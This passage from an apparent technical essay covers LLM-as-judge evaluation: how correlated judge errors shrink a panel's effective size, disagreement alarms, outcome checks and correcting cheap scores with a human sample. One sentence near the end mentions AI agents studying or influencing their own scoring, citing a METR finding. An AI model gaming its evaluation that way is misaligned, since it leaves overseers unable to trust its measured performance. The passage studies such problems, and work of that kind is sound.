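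### How much ten judges are worth

Most tasks in reward design have no formal statement to prove, so researchers often ask several judges and trust the result if they agree. This helps less when the judges tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose that each of $n$ judges gives a score equal to the true value plus an error. The errors average zero and have variance $s^2$, and the errors of any two judges have correlation $r$. To find the variance of the average error, we add up $n$ variances of $s^2$ and $n(n-1)$ covariances of $rs^2$, then divide by $n^2$:

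$$\frac{n s^2 + n(n-1)\,r s^2}{n^2} = s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right).$$

Averaging ten judges with uncorrelated errors reduces the error variance to a tenth of a single judge's. If the correlation $r$ between any two judges' errors is 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.55 of a single judge's. A hundred judges would reduce it to 0.505, because averaging removes only the part of the error that the judges don't share. In general, $n$ judges do as well as $n/(1 + (n-1)r)$ judges with uncorrelated errors, which is about 1.8 for ten judges with $r = 0.5$.

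Several groups have measured $r$ for language models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. *SynthAVE* (2026) tested 21 judge configurations that label data for online shops. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers.

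| Judges | Number | Average error correlation | Equivalent number of unrelated judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from seven companies (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Configurations for shopping data (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Five small open models with two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
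| Six leading models and five small ones (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Unanimity among judges is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. When all nine of Kohli's judges gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges with the same average accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when unanimous. Using models from different companies helps only a little. In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between those from different families.

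GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would by chance. Part of this may come from errors in the answer key. Suppose that 4% of the pairs have the wrong label and that every judge picks the truly better answer on those pairs. All three would then count as wrong on the same pairs. If each judge also makes unrelated mistakes that bring its apparent error rate to 8%, the correlation is about 0.48 even though the judges share no real mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the labels made little difference to the correlation among the small models. But those models were already wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so a few bad labels would affect their correlation much less.

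Adding weaker models to a panel can help a little. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the panel went from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8, and the accuracy of its majority vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. Part of that gain may come from the scoring, which counted a tied vote as wrong, because only the six-model panel could tie. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each still did better alone, at 93.3%. The small models were more independent than the leading ones but worse at telling good answers from bad.

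The formula also leaves out errors that every judge makes on every case, because it assumes that errors average zero. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) gives an example from tests in which a language model plays the customer. These simulated customers are especially poor stand-ins for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A panel could agree perfectly on how well an assistant handled the simulated conversations and still be wrong about how it would serve real speakers. Judges who read the same misleading transcript don't provide the convergence of different methods that Isaac relies on.

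### Disagreement as an alarm

If two judges give different answers to a question with one correct answer, at least one of them is wrong, and we know this without knowing the correct answer. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) turns this into a test in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*. The user decides how accurate the judges need to be, and a program searches the possible answer keys for one that would make both judges accurate enough. If it finds none, it raises an alarm, which is never false because at least one judge must be less accurate than required.

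His example uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, each with three possible verdicts: answer A is better, answer B is better, or a tie. GPT-4 and a panel of the benchmark's authors agreed on 16 comparisons and disagreed on 9. So they made at least 9 errors between them, and one of them made at least 5. If the user required each judge to be right on at least 21 of the 25, the alarm would go off.

Corrada-Emmanuel draws a stronger conclusion, that at least one judge must be right less than half the time on one of the three kinds of verdict. The counts don't support this, because an answer key with 6 comparisons that A should win, 14 that B should win and 5 ties would make both judges at least 60% accurate on every kind. The method is sound, but the alarm he describes should not have gone off in this example.

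Measured against the majority view of human experts, GPT-4 made 11 errors and the panel made 10, for a total of 21, far more than the minimum of 9 that their disagreements could prove. Some of the remaining errors came from comparisons where both judges gave the same wrong verdict, which can't be detected by checking the verdicts against each other. Rewarding two judges for agreeing would therefore remove the disagreements that reveal errors without making either judge more accurate.

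The alarm also doesn't show which judge is wrong. If a researcher adds an answer key and the alarm goes off, the key may be at fault. Using the alarm also assumes that a correct answer exists, but two people who prefer different gaits may both be reporting their preferences accurately. It is easier to fault a judge that passes a recording under one wording of an instruction and fails it under an equivalent wording, because its two verdicts on the same recording contradict each other.

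### Outcomes in the world

A judge's opinion of the robot doesn't affect whether water reached the bucket, so Yin counts physical measurements and the results of running a program as independent evidence. Yin also distinguishes between evidence that someone authorised an action, evidence that the action happened, and evidence that an answer is correct. If an assistant books a flight, a confirmation message can show that the user approved it, and the airline's database can show that the seat is reserved, but neither shows that the flight arrives in time for the wedding the user wants to attend.

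A badly chosen outcome can also be easy to achieve by accident. Caban reports that agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks in one benchmark. Presumably many of those tasks involved requests the agent should refuse, so an unchanged database counted as success. The database was accurate, but checking it couldn't distinguish a sensible refusal from an agent doing nothing.

Good outcome measurements can be expensive. Dell and Rambachan discuss economists who use satellite images of lights at night to estimate how much people consume. The images don't show consumption directly, so checking the estimates means surveying households in person. Researchers often use satellites because they can't survey the region they care about, and a model that works where surveys exist may do worse in that region. A similar problem arises when designers test robots only in a simulator. A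 force reading from a simulated arm may be independent of the model that judges the video, but it still depends on the simulator's physics.

All these checks also lose their independence if the system being tested can study or influence its own scoring, as METR (2026) found in its August investigation of AI agents.

### Correcting a cheap score with a trusted sample

When careful measurement costs too much to use everywhere, researchers can apply it to a random sample and use the results to correct a cheaper measure. Dell and Rambachan give the formula for an average. If a cheap judge gives each of $N$ cases a score $\hat m_i$, and people carefully label a random sample of $n$ cases with values $m_i$, the corrected average is

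$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all}} \hat m_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{sample}} (m_i - \hat m_i).$$

Suppose a model judge grades 10,000 recordings of a robot and passes 78%. People then check a random sample of 200. The judge had passed 164 of these, but people reject 20 of those passes and accept 2 recordings that the judge had failed. The judge's pass rate in the sample was therefore too high by 18 out of 200, or 9 percentage points. Subtracting this from 78% gives a corrected pass rate of 69%.

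People passed 146 of the 200 recordings, which gives an estimate of 73% without the judge. The sample happened to be slightly easy, since the judge passed 82% of it but only 78% of all the recordings, and the correction adjusts for this. The corrected figure has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for the human labels alone. People would have to check nearly twice as many recordings to match that precision without the judge.

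The method makes no assumption about how the judge works. Even a judge that gave random verdicts would yield a valid corrected average, though a less precise one. The method does depend on how people choose the sample. If they check only the recordings that the judge failed, they will never find the bad ones it passed. They can still check some kinds of recording more often than others. For example, they could check every recording on which two judges disagree, since careful labels are likely to matter most there, and one in 50 of the rest, giving each of the latter a weight of 50.

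A correct average doesn't make the individual scores correct. In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Žliobaitė (2026) imagines two thermometers that use machine learning and pass the usual accuracy tests, even though the gap between their readings changes with the temperature. Similarly, one judge might be too generous to fast robots and another to slow ones, and correcting the overall pass rate would leave both biases in place. A search for the highest-scoring robot could still pick the wrong one. The sample also describes only the robots in it, so designers need a new sample when further training changes how the robots behave.

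The human labels are also only as good as the standard people apply. Dell and Rambachan use "ground truth" to mean the result of carefully applying a well-specified definition, and they warn that labels with arbitrary errors can't correct a model with arbitrary errors. Suppose people in the robot example label recordings by watching video, and in 5% of all runs the robot looks fine but presses too hard on a patient's arm. The true proportion of acceptable runs is then 64%, not the 69% estimated from the labels. Checking 2,000 recordings instead of 200 would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 64%. A force sensor would detect the runs that video misses, once people had agreed on a limit for the force.
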